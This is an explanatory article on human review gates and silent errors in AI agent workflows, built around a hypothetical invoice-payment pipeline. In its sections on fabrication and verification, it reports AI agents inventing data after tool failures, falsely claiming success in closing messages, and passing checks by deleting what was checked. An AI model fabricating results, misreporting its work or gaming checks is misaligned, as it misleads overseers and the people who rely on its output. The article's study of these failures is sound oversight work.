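# Human review gates in AI agent workflows: where to place them, what to record, and how they help find silent errors

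## What a review gate is and what it can do

A review gate is a point in an automated workflow where a person examines the work of an AI agent and approves, edits or rejects it. Companies put gates into workflows that can do something expensive or hard to reverse, such as paying a bill, deleting data or merging code into a live product. Each gate takes up a reviewer's time and often delays the work, which limits how many a workflow can have.

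An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. Definitions vary, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features instead of a strict definition: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a goal set by a user. A tool call is one request by the agent to a program or service, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a payment. Many gates sit directly before a tool call because that is when an agent's output starts to have consequences.

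### The invoice workflow

A workflow is an ordered or branching set of steps, some of them done by agents, that turns an input into a result or an action. For example, a company's workflow for paying suppliers might fetch 200 invoices from a mailbox every night, extract the supplier, amount and bank details from each, match each to a purchase order, draft a payment, and release the payment to the bank. Ordinary code can fetch the invoices, but an agent is better suited to the extraction and matching, since suppliers lay out their invoices differently and order numbers can be missing or mistyped.

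The workflow starts at two in the morning. It is an unattended run, meaning nobody is watching it or available to answer a question. About 1% of the invoices, or two on an average night, come out wrong without any error message. A person needs two minutes to check one invoice properly by opening the original and comparing it with the order and the payment. The company is hypothetical, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

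Other errors are obvious when they happen. If a supplier sends a damaged PDF, for example, the extraction tool can't open it, the step fails, and the workflow alerts someone. That person loses a few minutes, but no money has moved and nobody has to search for the problem.

A silent error is a wrong result or a missing action that produces no exception, failed status or alert. For example, another supplier's invoice might list €2,040 of goods and, lower down, a €200 credit for items the company returned, leaving €1,840 to pay. The agent extracts €2,040 as the amount due. The purchase order was also for €2,040, so the match succeeds, all five steps finish normally, and the workflow releases a payment that is €200 too high.

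Restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented this, because the agent was allowed to read that invoice and pay that supplier. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes confining agents to a declared set of permitted behaviours, but acknowledges that a run can stay within those limits and still miss its objective on accuracy or completeness. A success message is also weak evidence that a task succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a restart command that exits with code zero, which conventionally signals success, although the service never became healthy.

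### Why nobody can review everything

One remedy is to have someone check every invoice. At two minutes each, 200 invoices take 400 minutes, or six hours and forty minutes. If the batch contains about two errors and the reviewer catches them all, that is about 200 minutes of reading per error. The share of errors that a reviewer catches is called the detection rate. If it were 50%, the reviewer would spend about 400 minutes for each error caught.

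If errors occur independently across invoices, there would be no errors to find on about 13% of nights (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), but the reviewer can't know in advance which nights those are. Over a year of nightly runs, the checking would take more than 2,400 hours, more than one full-time job, and that time grows in proportion to the number of invoices.

IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), which covers testing agents before release, similarly objects that human review of every transcript and tool call becomes expensive, slow and inconsistent. One response is to limit each reviewer's workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also proposes that automated policy can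 handle low-risk, reversible actions without a person.

Approving the whole night's batch at once would take less of the reviewer's time, but they wouldn't notice the missed credit. If the average invoice is €3,000, the reviewer sees a total of around €600,000, and the €200 overpayment changes it by about 0.03%. They might still notice a total ten times the usual amount.

### Three forms of gate

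In practice, people check some of the work at some of the steps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common patterns: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation when a warning sign appears.

When a gate requires approval before an action, the workflow prepares the action and then stops. The action the gate guards is called the protected action. For invoices, the most natural choice is the release of payments. The agent drafts payments overnight, and in the morning a person approves, edits or rejects them before any money leaves. Mistakes the reviewer catches at this point are easy to fix. However, the review delays payment, which is harmless for an invoice due in three weeks but less so for one due today.

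With review after an action, the agent acts first and a person inspects the result. In the version that Zhou and colleagues describe, this happens before the system commits the result or continues, so whether a review comes before or after the action depends on what counts as the action. Someone who reads the drafts in the morning is reviewing the drafting after the fact and approving the release in advance. If they review only after the release, they can only ask the bank for a recall or the supplier for a refund.

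With escalation, the workflow runs by itself until a warning sign appears. Zhou and colleagues mention sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as signs. An accounts team might add a change in a supplier's bank details since the last payment. Escalation takes the least review time of the three forms. If the rules pick out 20 invoices a night, reviewing them takes 40 minutes.

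A silent error, by definition, has set off none of the existing alarms. The invoice with the missed credit comes from a familiar supplier, is for an ordinary amount, and matches its order perfectly. Escalation will find it only if someone has thought of a sign of that kind of mistake. If the rules are no better than chance at picking out silent errors, the 20 invoices flagged each night will contain 0.2 silent errors on average, or one every five nights.

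A single workflow can use all three forms. Zhou and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and each tool. IMDA describes a range of such settings, from a person approving everything the agent does to the agent working without approval, where a person may audit its actions afterwards. An intermediate setting might require approval only for payments above a certain amount.

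### Hard gates, soft gates and checkpoints

A hard gate stops the workflow until a person decides. A soft gate lets the workflow continue but notifies the person, who can undo the action. Approval before an action is a hard gate. Review after an action is usually a soft gate, and an escalation can be either.

The difference between hard and soft gates matters most when no reviewer responds, as is normal overnight. A hard gate holds a payment until someone reviews it, while a soft gate lets the payment go through and sends a notification, so the payment stands if nobody reads the notification. A soft gate therefore depends on being able to undo the action. If the agent files an invoice under the wrong cost category, a person can move it the next day without harm, so a soft gate is enough. But IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions, alongside permanently deleting data and sending communications,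 and recommends that systems deny an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable. That points to a hard gate at the step that releases the payment.

A workflow that pauses for review needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its state from which it can resume. The documentation for LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agent workflows, describes the sequence. The developer's code calls an interrupt function at the chosen point. LangGraph then saves the state, passes the proposed action to the reviewer's program, and waits indefinitely. When the reviewer approves, rejects or edits the work, the run resumes with that response as its input.

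A hard gate needs a checkpoint, but a workflow can save checkpoints without having a gate. LangGraph can save one at every step with no person involved, partly so that a failed run can restart from its last successful step. A two-step example in LangChain's documentation produces four checkpoints: one before the input arrives, one after it arrives, and one after each step. On the same pattern, the five-step invoice workflow would produce seven, and quite possibly no one would ever look at any of them.

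The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Luo and Leon-Garcia's "human-in-the-loop checkpoints" are review gates. The system pauses the action, shows a reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), however, a "gate" is a small deterministic program that inspects a proposed tool call and allows or rejects it without human involvement. Jarmak uses "mechanical gate" for a barrier that blocks an action until some condition holds, and "attentional gate" for one that shows a person evidence and requires a decision. A review gate is attentional, though it usually needs a mechanical part to enforce the person's decision.

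### Stopping an action and measuring the work

A review gate can stop a bad action, and it can record what the agent proposed, what the reviewer thought of it and what the reviewer changed. It's easy to build a gate that does one and assume it also does the other.

Stopping depends on how the gate connects to the rest of the workflow. If a reviewer rejects a payment and the release step never checks for rejections, the money leaves anyway. "A gate that cannot change execution records assent and nothing more," as Jarmak puts it. I would qualify that slightly

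The company still learns from a sincere rejection that the agent got that invoice wrong, even if the rejection comes too late to affect the payment.

Some reviews are designed to measure errors, not stop them. Suppose that each morning a person checks a random sample of 20 invoices paid the previous night. This takes 40 minutes and, on average, finds one error every five days, but the money has already gone, so the check offers almost no protection. Over 30 nights, though, the person checks 600 invoices and, if they miss nothing, should find about six errors, give or take two or three. This gives a rough estimate of an error rate that no alert or status message would have revealed. Checking the 20 invoices that escalation rules pick out would take just as long but wouldn't give this estimate, because the rules select unusual invoices and the other 180 may contain errors more or less often.

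According to *Guarded Commits* (2026), the permission systems in Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Workspace gate tool calls before they run but produce no approval record. A user can prevent damage by refusing a destructive command, but a colleague who wants to know a month later how often the agent proposes such commands has no records to count.

A record can also omit the reviewer's corrections. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or its target. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would repeat the same mistakes if it ran alone. Similarly, suppose a reviewer in the invoice workflow changes €2,040 to €1,840, fixes one other invoice and approves all 200. If the system stores only the final decisions, the log shows 200 approvals and an apparent error rate of zero, so the system must also store the edits to show that there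 were two errors and what they were.

*A-SAW* (2026), a workflow in which agents draft software architecture documents, does both jobs. Every draft must pass through an approval gate that involves two roles, and the revision history records each change between the agent's draft and the approved version, along with the reviewer who asked for it.

A system can also have every part of a review gate and do neither job. Luo and Leon-Garcia had a script approve every review request in their prototype so that the runs could finish unattended. The gates intercepted the actions and the audit log recorded the approvals, but no person judged anything. Luo and Leon-Garcia say this, and the log marks the approvals as scripted. A tired reviewer who clicks "approve" 200 times without reading would leave a very similar log, but without that mark.

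For silent errors, what a gate records can be more useful than the individual mistakes it stops. Catching the missed credit at a gate saves €200 once. If the record shows that reviewers keep correcting totals for the same reason, the company can write a detector, an automatic check for silent errors during or after a run. This one would search each invoice for a credit line and compare the amount due with the draft payment. It could check all 200 invoices every night, including the ones that no person opens.

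## How errors stay silent in unattended runs

The company can write a detector for missed credits once a reviewer has noticed a few, but in an unattended run, weeks can pass before anyone notices an error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines how long errors stayed hidden in one agent system, what hid them, and who eventually found them.

Wu, an independent researcher, owns and operates the system, a personal assistant that sends its results over WhatsApp and Discord. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac, including a nightly analysis of Wu's notes and an evening digest. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 checks against a written list of rules. Even so, 22 failures occurred between 9 April and 2 June 2026 while every automatic indicator stayed green. Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, although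 the paper also describes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed.

### Five classes of silent failure

Wu first sorted the incidents by the job that failed, but the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs. Wu therefore replaced that scheme with five classes based on how each error went unnoticed.

**Environment quirks** account for one incident and six smaller events within other incidents. The code is correct, but the live machine behaves differently from the one the developers tested it on. The Mac's version of awk, a text-processing tool, aborts when it reads an invalid character. This stopped the script that monitored the other jobs, and the script stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

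Four incidents involved **mistaken design assumptions**. In one, a component looked for a settings file in three places, but the deployment process had put the file in a fourth. The component fell back to running without its filter for five days. It logged this, but nobody read the entry. The unit tests passed because their test files followed the same wrong layout.

Five incidents involved **swallowed or diluted errors**. In one, the evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider's response included this explanation, but three layers of software each dropped part of it, and the alert that reached the owner didn't show what to fix.

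Four incidents were **fabrications**, in which a language model turned bad or unlabelled input into a believable false statement. For example, the evening digest received a list of papers relevant to the owner's project, inferred that the project had launched, and announced the public release of a version that existed only in an internal changelog.

**Omitted steps and misleading diagnostics** account for eight incidents. In one, the developers built, tested and deployed a new daily job, but it never ran because nobody added the line that schedules it. In the 13-hour incident, the assistant saved notes in a file whose name had a special meaning to the system. From then on, the assistant answered every message with a code that the system strips before sending, so the owner received nothing.

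The 60-day silence also belongs to this last class. Backups to an external drive kept failing because macOS denies scheduled jobs access to the disk by default. The same restriction blocked the operators' investigation tools, which returned empty output that the diagnosis script recorded as normal. The operators ruled out six explanations before they found the denials in the operating system's audit log.

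Wu observes that ordinary bugs in code tended to surface quickly, while the errors that went unnoticed longest occurred where no tests run, such as in deployment and operating-system permissions. This pattern comes from only 22 incidents in one system, but it makes sense that an error lasts longer where nothing checks for it.

### The platform crisis, step by step

One fabrication incident, in a nightly job that reads about 290 notes, began with a single bad character. The job has two stages: a language model first extracts points of interest from the notes, and a model then looks for connections between them.

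1. Some text that the system had collected from the web contained a malformed Unicode character.
2. The character caused an exception while the job was writing a request to the model, which left the request incomplete.
3. The software that forwards requests to models rejected the incomplete request with an HTTP 400 error.
4. The first stage printed the error message to its standard output, the channel from which the calling program collected results. The program therefore stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a point of interest from the notes.
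5. The second stage asked a model to find connections in the stored text. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no crisis.
6. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

The most important fix was a three-character change that sent log messages to the separate error channel, so they could no longer mix with results.

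Wu calls this kind of failure fail-plausible, meaning that a system turns an internal error into output that is coherent, fits the context and is false. This is worse for the reader than a missing alarm, because a well-written digest that arrives on schedule gives them a reason to think the job worked, while they might wonder why if no digest came.

Two experiments suggest that step 4, where the error stopped being marked as an error, was the crucial point. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model for values it could get only from a tool, then made the tool return nothing usable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value as real or gave a made-up reason for withholding one. When the tool's response carried the status "error", Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small Google model, gave no dishonest answers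 under their standard prompt. When the status was "ok", it answered dishonestly 45.3% of the time for a redacted value, 23.3% for a corrupted one and 8.1% for an empty result. These figures come from one model using simulated tools, and no test case put an error message where the data should be, so the match with the platform crisis is close but inexact.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four agents using real files and databases. Overall, 17.3% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data, even though the fault had no effect in some of those runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agents reported the problem or gave no result in 78.1% of runs.

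In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported revenue of 32,000 "across all rows", but the correct total was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it. The strongest of the four agents, which used DeepSeek-V4, fabricated values in 5.5% of all its runs but in 27.2% of those with partial data. Telling agents never to invent values made no difference with partial data, presumably because an agent that hasn't detected the missing data can't recognize that it is inventing anything.

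The same thing could happen with an invoice. If a three-page PDF loads without its last page, which lists a €200 credit, the agent will extract a total of €2,040 that matches the two pages it read.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Nearly every incident in Wu's record had three layers of causes. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, such as the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, here the mixing of log messages with results. The concealer is whatever hides it from people, such as a status file that always reads "ok". In the platform crisis, the model's fluent prose was arguably a major concealer.

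Wu argues that repairing only an error's trigger is superficial, because new triggers, such as malformed characters, will always appear, whereas operators can control what amplifies and conceals the error. In one case, the operators fixed a script that was missing an import statement, but two days later an automated editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts.

For the missed credit, the trigger is a supplier who prints credits in an unusual place. The amplifier is that every later step reuses the extracted amount without checking the invoice. The concealer is the purchase order, which happens to be for €2,040 and so seems to confirm the wrong figure. Teaching the agent that supplier's layout would remove the trigger. Comparing each draft payment with the original invoice would also help when another supplier uses an unusual layout.

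An agent's own report can also hide an error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. The agent claimed success in its closing message in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, for instance by confirming a refund that the database didn't contain. In the failed telecom runs, the figure was 3%. This may be because the simulated telecom customer could check whether the problem was fixed, but telecom was the only setting where this was possible, and its tasks differed in other ways. A supplier waiting for a payment can similarly notice that it hasn't arrived, but a supplier who has been overpaid has less reason to complain.

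### Who noticed

People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output as an ordinary user would. They noticed that a digest "looked shallow", or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Wu later set aside 30 minutes a week for this kind of reading, with no coding allowed, and continued to find more failures this way than through the automatic checks.

The 70% is a rough figure. Wu describes the shares of incidents people found through each channel as qualitative, and rates other channels "high" or "rising" instead of giving numbers. Unit tests found almost none of the incidents, but this is a selection effect, since an error the tests caught would never have become a silent incident. Wu also acknowledges that the system's owner may have been unusually attentive.

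Other organisations report a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between 2020 and early 2024, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Those incidents include obvious failures such as outages, which monitors detect easily, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

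Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the company's coding agent worse in spring 2026. Users complained, but internal use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first. One change contained a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning. The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and stayed in the product for 15 days.

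Reading the output can also miss failures that leave no text. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up, Wu labelled 24 incidents by whether a program that reads the system's messages could have detected them. Sixteen left no relevant text to read, for instance because a job had never run or a process had died. (The program Wu then built recognised all six test cases of known patterns but none of the four cases of new patterns.) A person can still notice some of the sixteen if they know what should have arrived. Similarly, a reviewer who carefully checks 180 draft payments won't notice that the workflow failed to fetch 20 invoices unless they know there should be 200.

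### What the earlier checks could have caught

Partway through the study, the operators reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks that existed before each one could have caught it. No incident could have been fully caught, though in two cases the checks could have given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15, the cause was a kind of problem that no check had ever covered.

They also asked whether the checks added after each incident would prevent the same kind of failure from recurring. For 13 of the 15 incidents (87%), they judged that the new checks would go at least halfway toward preventing a repeat. Wu concludes that an audit is good at preventing repeat failures but poor at predicting new ones.

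The conclusion is plausible, but the 0% is weaker evidence for it than it looks. An incident entered the collection only if every automatic indicator had stayed green, so the 15 could not include a failure that the earlier checks had fully caught. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many other failures those checks prevented. The 87% doesn't have this problem, but it is a judgement by the people who had just written the new checks, and most of the failures they were judging had not yet recurred.

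The classification is similarly weak because Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped to build the system and write the paper, sorted the incidents without an independent reviewer. Undiscovered failures are also missing, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may be more than 60 days. Wu acknowledges most of this and presents the frequencies as a description of one system. The incidents are better evidence than the percentages because each has a published investigation that traces its causes.

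### Checks that had tested nothing

Of the 827 rule checks, 67 had never tested anything. Each check was a short piece of code in a configuration file, and the program that ran the checks looked for the code under a particular field name. In these 67 cases the code was under a different name, so for months the program ran an empty string, encountered no error and recorded a pass.

The operators discovered it through a practice Wu calls sabotage validation. Whenever they add a check, they deliberately break the rule it protects, confirm that the check fails, and then undo the change. One new check still passed after they broke its rule, and investigating it led them to the other empty checks.

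*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) uses the term "vacuous pass" for a check that reports success without having examined what it was supposed to examine. This can happen even when the check's code runs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that an agent can pass a check by deleting the thing being checked, if the check accepts its absence. In the invoice workflow, a check that no draft payment exceeds its purchase order will pass on a night when the workflow drafts no payments.

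To test the detector for missed credits, the company could run a copy of the workflow with no connection to the bank and give it an invoice with a €200 credit that the draft payment ignores. If the detector raises no alarm, it doesn't work. Seeded errors test human reviewers the same way. A successful test shows only that the detector can catch the mistake someone thought to introduce, and in most of the incidents Wu audited, nobody had anticipated the mistake.

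### Loud and silent failures

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) catalogue failures in gateways, the software that passes requests from an application to several AI model providers. They call a failure loud if it produces a signal that ordinary monitoring picks up, such as an error code or a crash. A silent failure returns HTTP 200, the code for success, and passes every health check while corrupting the content.

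Pandey and Singh catalogue five failures, three loud and two silent. In one loud failure, 100 agents lost their connection to a provider at the same moment and all retried at the same fixed interval, which overloaded the provider again each time. In one silent failure, a gateway kept the histories of different conversations in a shared store, and simultaneous requests overwrote each other. With five conversations at once, almost all kept their context. With 100, only about 28% did, yet every request still returned HTTP 200. Pandey and Singh noticed the problem only because they were measuring how well conversations held together.

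Wu instead counts a failure as silent if no person receives a signal they can act on. The evening digest that failed with "502: Bad Gateway" is silent by Wu's definition but not by Pandey and Singh's. Pandey and Singh's narrower definition is more useful for a review gate, because even an uninformative alert gives someone a reason to look.

Neither collection shows what share of failures are silent. Wu included only silent ones. Pandey and Singh have five entries, two from their own stress tests and three from public bug reports. They argue that bug reports under-represent silent failures because people report what they notice. They also say that no layer of the software produces only loud or only silent failures, but in their catalogue each layer that has an entry has only one kind. A company that wants to know its own rate of silent errors has to measure it, for example with the random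 sample of 20 paid invoices a day.

### Silent errors in the invoice workflow

The table below lists some ways the nightly run could go wrong without an alert. An error is "visible" at a step if someone who compared the step's output with the right evidence could see it, whether or not anyone does. Most of these errors are visible before the money leaves, but few can be seen from the draft payment alone.

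| Silent error | First visible at | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler never starts the workflow | Before the first step | No record of a run that night |
| The mailbox returns only 180 of the 200 invoices | Fetch | The number of invoices in the mailbox |
| The last page of a PDF fails to load | Extract | The page count of the original |
| The agent overlooks a €200 credit | Extract | The credit line on the invoice |
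| A missing line shifts the extracted values, so a date ends up in the supplier field | Extract | A value of the wrong kind in the field |
| The order search returns nothing, with a success status, and the agent makes up an order number | Match | No such number in the purchasing system |
| A supplier sends the same bill twice under different invoice numbers | Match | An earlier invoice for the full order |
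| The draft uses an old bank account from the supplier's record | Draft | The bank details on the invoice, confirmed with the supplier |
| The bank accepts the payment request but never makes the transfer | Release | The next bank statement |

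## Choosing which steps need a gate

An error can enter the invoice workflow at any of its five steps, but checking every invoice at every step, at two minutes per check, would take one person more than 33 hours for one night's batch. The company therefore has to choose which steps to gate. There are two good reasons to put a gate at a particular step.

A step needs a gate if the next action is hard to undo, such as releasing a payment, or if an error at that step would spread into later ones. If the agent misreads an amount during extraction, the wrong figure goes into the purchase order match, the draft and the payment, and a later step can make it look more credible.

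*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also recommends human attention where uncertainty is high and where an action affects people other than the person who delegated the task. Both can be part of an estimate of expected harm, since uncertainty makes an error more likely and harm to other people makes it more serious.

### Run, notify or wait for approval

A common scheme sorts an agent's actions into three levels by impact and reversibility. In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk, reversible actions run without human involvement. Medium-risk actions also run, but an operator is notified (a soft gate). High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval (a hard gate). AWS warns that treating every action alike either slows routine work or lets a serious mistake through.

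The five invoice steps could be sorted like this:

| Step | Remedy if it goes wrong | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Fetch the invoices again | Run |
| Extract | Extract the values again | Run |
| Match | Reverse the match and tell anyone who relied on it | Notify |
| Draft | Delete the draft | Run |
| Release | Ask the bank for a recall or the supplier for a refund | Wait for approval |

Matching is at the middle level on the assumption that it marks a purchase order as billed, which purchasing staff can see and might act on. If nobody else uses that information, matching can run without review.

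The scheme puts extraction at the lowest level, although the missed credit and several other silent errors begin there. A wrong number in a database field does no harm until a later step uses it, so a scheme based only on the immediate action will tend to miss errors that spread.

Choosing which steps need a gate doesn't settle how closely a person should look before approving. Someone approving the release of 200 payments could spend two minutes on each invoice or glance once at the total. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists high-impact, irreversible, external, novel and low-confidence actions as those that still need human review. That list doesn't narrow down the 200 payments, because all of them are external and hard to reverse.

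### When a review is worth its cost

Comparing the expected cost of an action with and without a review gives a more precise answer. Let *p* be the probability that the action is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *c* the cost of the review and *L* the avoidable loss, which is the extra cost of an error that gets through instead of being fixed at the gate.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the company pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The review is cheaper when

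*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

or, equivalently, when the avoidable loss is greater than *c* / (*p* × *d*).

Suppose a reviewer's time costs €60 an hour, so a two-minute check costs €2. If 1% of invoices are wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, the reviewer catches an average of one error in every 200 checks, at a cost of €2 / (0.01 × 0.5) = €400. The gate saves money only if an uncaught error would cost more than €400 on average.

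The threshold is inversely proportional to the share of errors a reviewer catches. It would fall to €200 with a perfect reviewer, but rise to €800 with one who catches a quarter of the errors and to €2,000 with one who catches a tenth. A company that assumes its reviewers catch everything will therefore pay for many reviews that cost more than they save.

If every error were like the missed credit, checking every invoice would cost €400 for each €200 saved. But some errors are worse. If half of them cost €200 and the other half send an average payment of €3,000 to the wrong account with no hope of recovery, the average avoidable loss is €1,600, and checking every invoice is easily worthwhile. (This assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching both kinds.)

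Both grounds for a gate affect this calculation. If an action is easy to undo, the avoidable loss is small, perhaps just the ten minutes it takes to request a refund from a cooperative supplier. If an error spreads, the avoidable loss can be larger because someone has to repair several records instead of one, and the error may be harder to detect later. The rule leaves out what the company learns from a review, so a random sample can be worth checking even when individual reviews cost more than they save.

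Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for values that software reads from financial documents. It uses the probability that a value is still wrong after review, which can include mistakes the reviewer introduces. These mistakes matter a lot when errors are rare. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors but also introduces an error into one in every 200 correct invoices. The error rate then falls only from 1% to 0.995%, and if the new errors cost as much as the old ones, the threshold rises from €400 to €40,000.

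#### Where the error probability comes from

An agent could in principle apply the rule itself and ask for a review whenever it is unsure enough. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) analyses the case where the human reviewer is always right. In that case, the agent should escalate when its probability of error is greater than the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs €2 and an error costs €400, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 99.5% sure.

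One study tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against an actual 78%, but its estimates in individual conditions ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

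Most of the models were small or are now old, so current ones may judge themselves better. Still, a 99.5% threshold leaves little room for error in the estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained one small model to work through the cost comparison. It chose correctly almost every time when the prompt included a measured accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time without one, because it made up a figure. A company can supply a measured error rate from the daily random sample of paid invoices.

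#### When review time is limited

If the reviewer has only 40 minutes, the company needs a way to choose 20 invoices. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that the cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving, and to stop early if the remaining reviews would cost more than they save. For example, a €30,000 payment with a 0.5% chance of going to the wrong account puts €150 at risk, while a €1,000 payment with a 5% chance puts €50 at risk. If detection rates and review costs are equal, the reviewer should check the €30,000 payment first, whereas a rule that escalates only on low confidence would select the €1,000 payment.

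Other work waits while a reviewer checks an invoice. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay as part of the cost of a review. If two minutes of checking also causes €1 of delay, the cost of the review rises from €2 to €3 and the threshold rises from €400 to €600. The threshold should therefore be higher on busy days.

The rule applies to a review at a definite point, such as before a payment. For a long task with no obvious stopping points, the company must also decide how often to review the work, which needs a different formula.

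### Checking early or late

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested how much the position of a check matters when errors spread through a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. The first agent extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third turns these into prose, and the fourth checks the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false values across 140 tasks right after the first agent finished, most of them shifted by 15–40% from the original figures.

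With no checks, 60.7% of the false values remained in the final reports. When Singh and Pawar ran a numeric check only at the end, 58.4% remained. When they ran the same check after every handoff between agents, 16.2% remained.

Each check was a small program that compared the numbers in an agent's output with reference values and allowed a difference of up to 2%. No person or language model was involved. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value.

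Timing explains only part of the gap between 58.4% and 16.2%. The end check could detect a false value but couldn't correct it, because no agent came after it, while the checks between agents passed corrections on to the next agent. A person at the end of a workflow can usually send the work back, so a late human gate may be more effective than the late check in this experiment.

Singh and Pawar also report that the check after the first agent detected 75.4% of the false values, the next check 51.7%, and the last check 10.7%. They conclude that almost 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the last handoff, which seems too pessimistic. Only about a quarter of the false values were still in the text at the last check, and the 10.7% appears to be a share of all 346. If so, the last check caught over 40% of those that remained.

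The paper's experiment without gates gives a better idea of how detection declines. A similar number-matching program detected 91.9% of the false values in the first agent's output and 67.1% in the final text. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that had to judge plausibility without reference values, detected 72.0% and 50.9%. Errors became harder to find, but each method still detected more than half of them in the final text.

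These percentages don't apply to human gates, because a person reads more slowly than a program, gets tired, and usually has no list of correct values. Three automatic checks added about 0.9 seconds to a run, whereas three human gates would require roughly three times as much review as one. The reason for checking early probably still applies. A reviewer can easily compare a cost of $71.2 billion with a filing, but would find it much harder to check a sentence about rising costs that an agent later derives from that figure. A check is most useful just before a step that makes the information harder to compare with its source.

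In the invoice workflow, the amount stays a number from extraction to release, so a reviewer at the release gate can still compare €2,040 with the original invoice, provided the gate shows both. This favours automatic checks straight after extraction and a human gate before release, rather than human gates at both points.

#### Placing checks under a budget

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of workflows, including ones that branch. They introduced faults at individual steps, for instance by changing an agent's instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output. They then ran the rest of the workflow and measured how much worse the final answer became. The experiments covered more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs.

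Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could repair them. Faults in the first step came next, since a misunderstanding there could affect every later step. Faults in the middle steps did the least damage, although middle steps that combined several inputs were more vulnerable than the others. The number of later steps that used a step's output made little difference.

Sherlock places a check on the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this placement gave more accurate results than random or evenly spaced checks.

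The full system also chooses which kind of check to use and lets later steps proceed while a check is running. On average, it was 18.3% more accurate than with no checks. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a system that searches for a good workflow by trial and error, and not waiting for checks to finish cut the total time by up to 48.7%. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the placement rule contributes. The checks were again automatic, but this time language models did them.

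Sherlock's rule starts with the last step, while Singh and Pawar recommend starting with the first handoff. The difference comes largely from where the errors began. Singh and Pawar inserted every false value at the start, and their last agent changed very little. In Sherlock, Ro and colleagues introduced faults at every step, including the last. An earlier check could not have caught the faults in that last step. A company that doesn't know where its errors begin is closer to Sherlock's situation.

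In the invoice workflow, the agent's steps are extraction, matching and drafting. Sherlock's rule would check the draft first and the extraction second. The human gate before release, where the irreversible action happens, can also serve as the check on the draft.

### Approving a plan, an action or a result

At a gate, a person can approve an agent's plan, each action as it comes up, or the finished work. Reviewers see different errors at each of these points.

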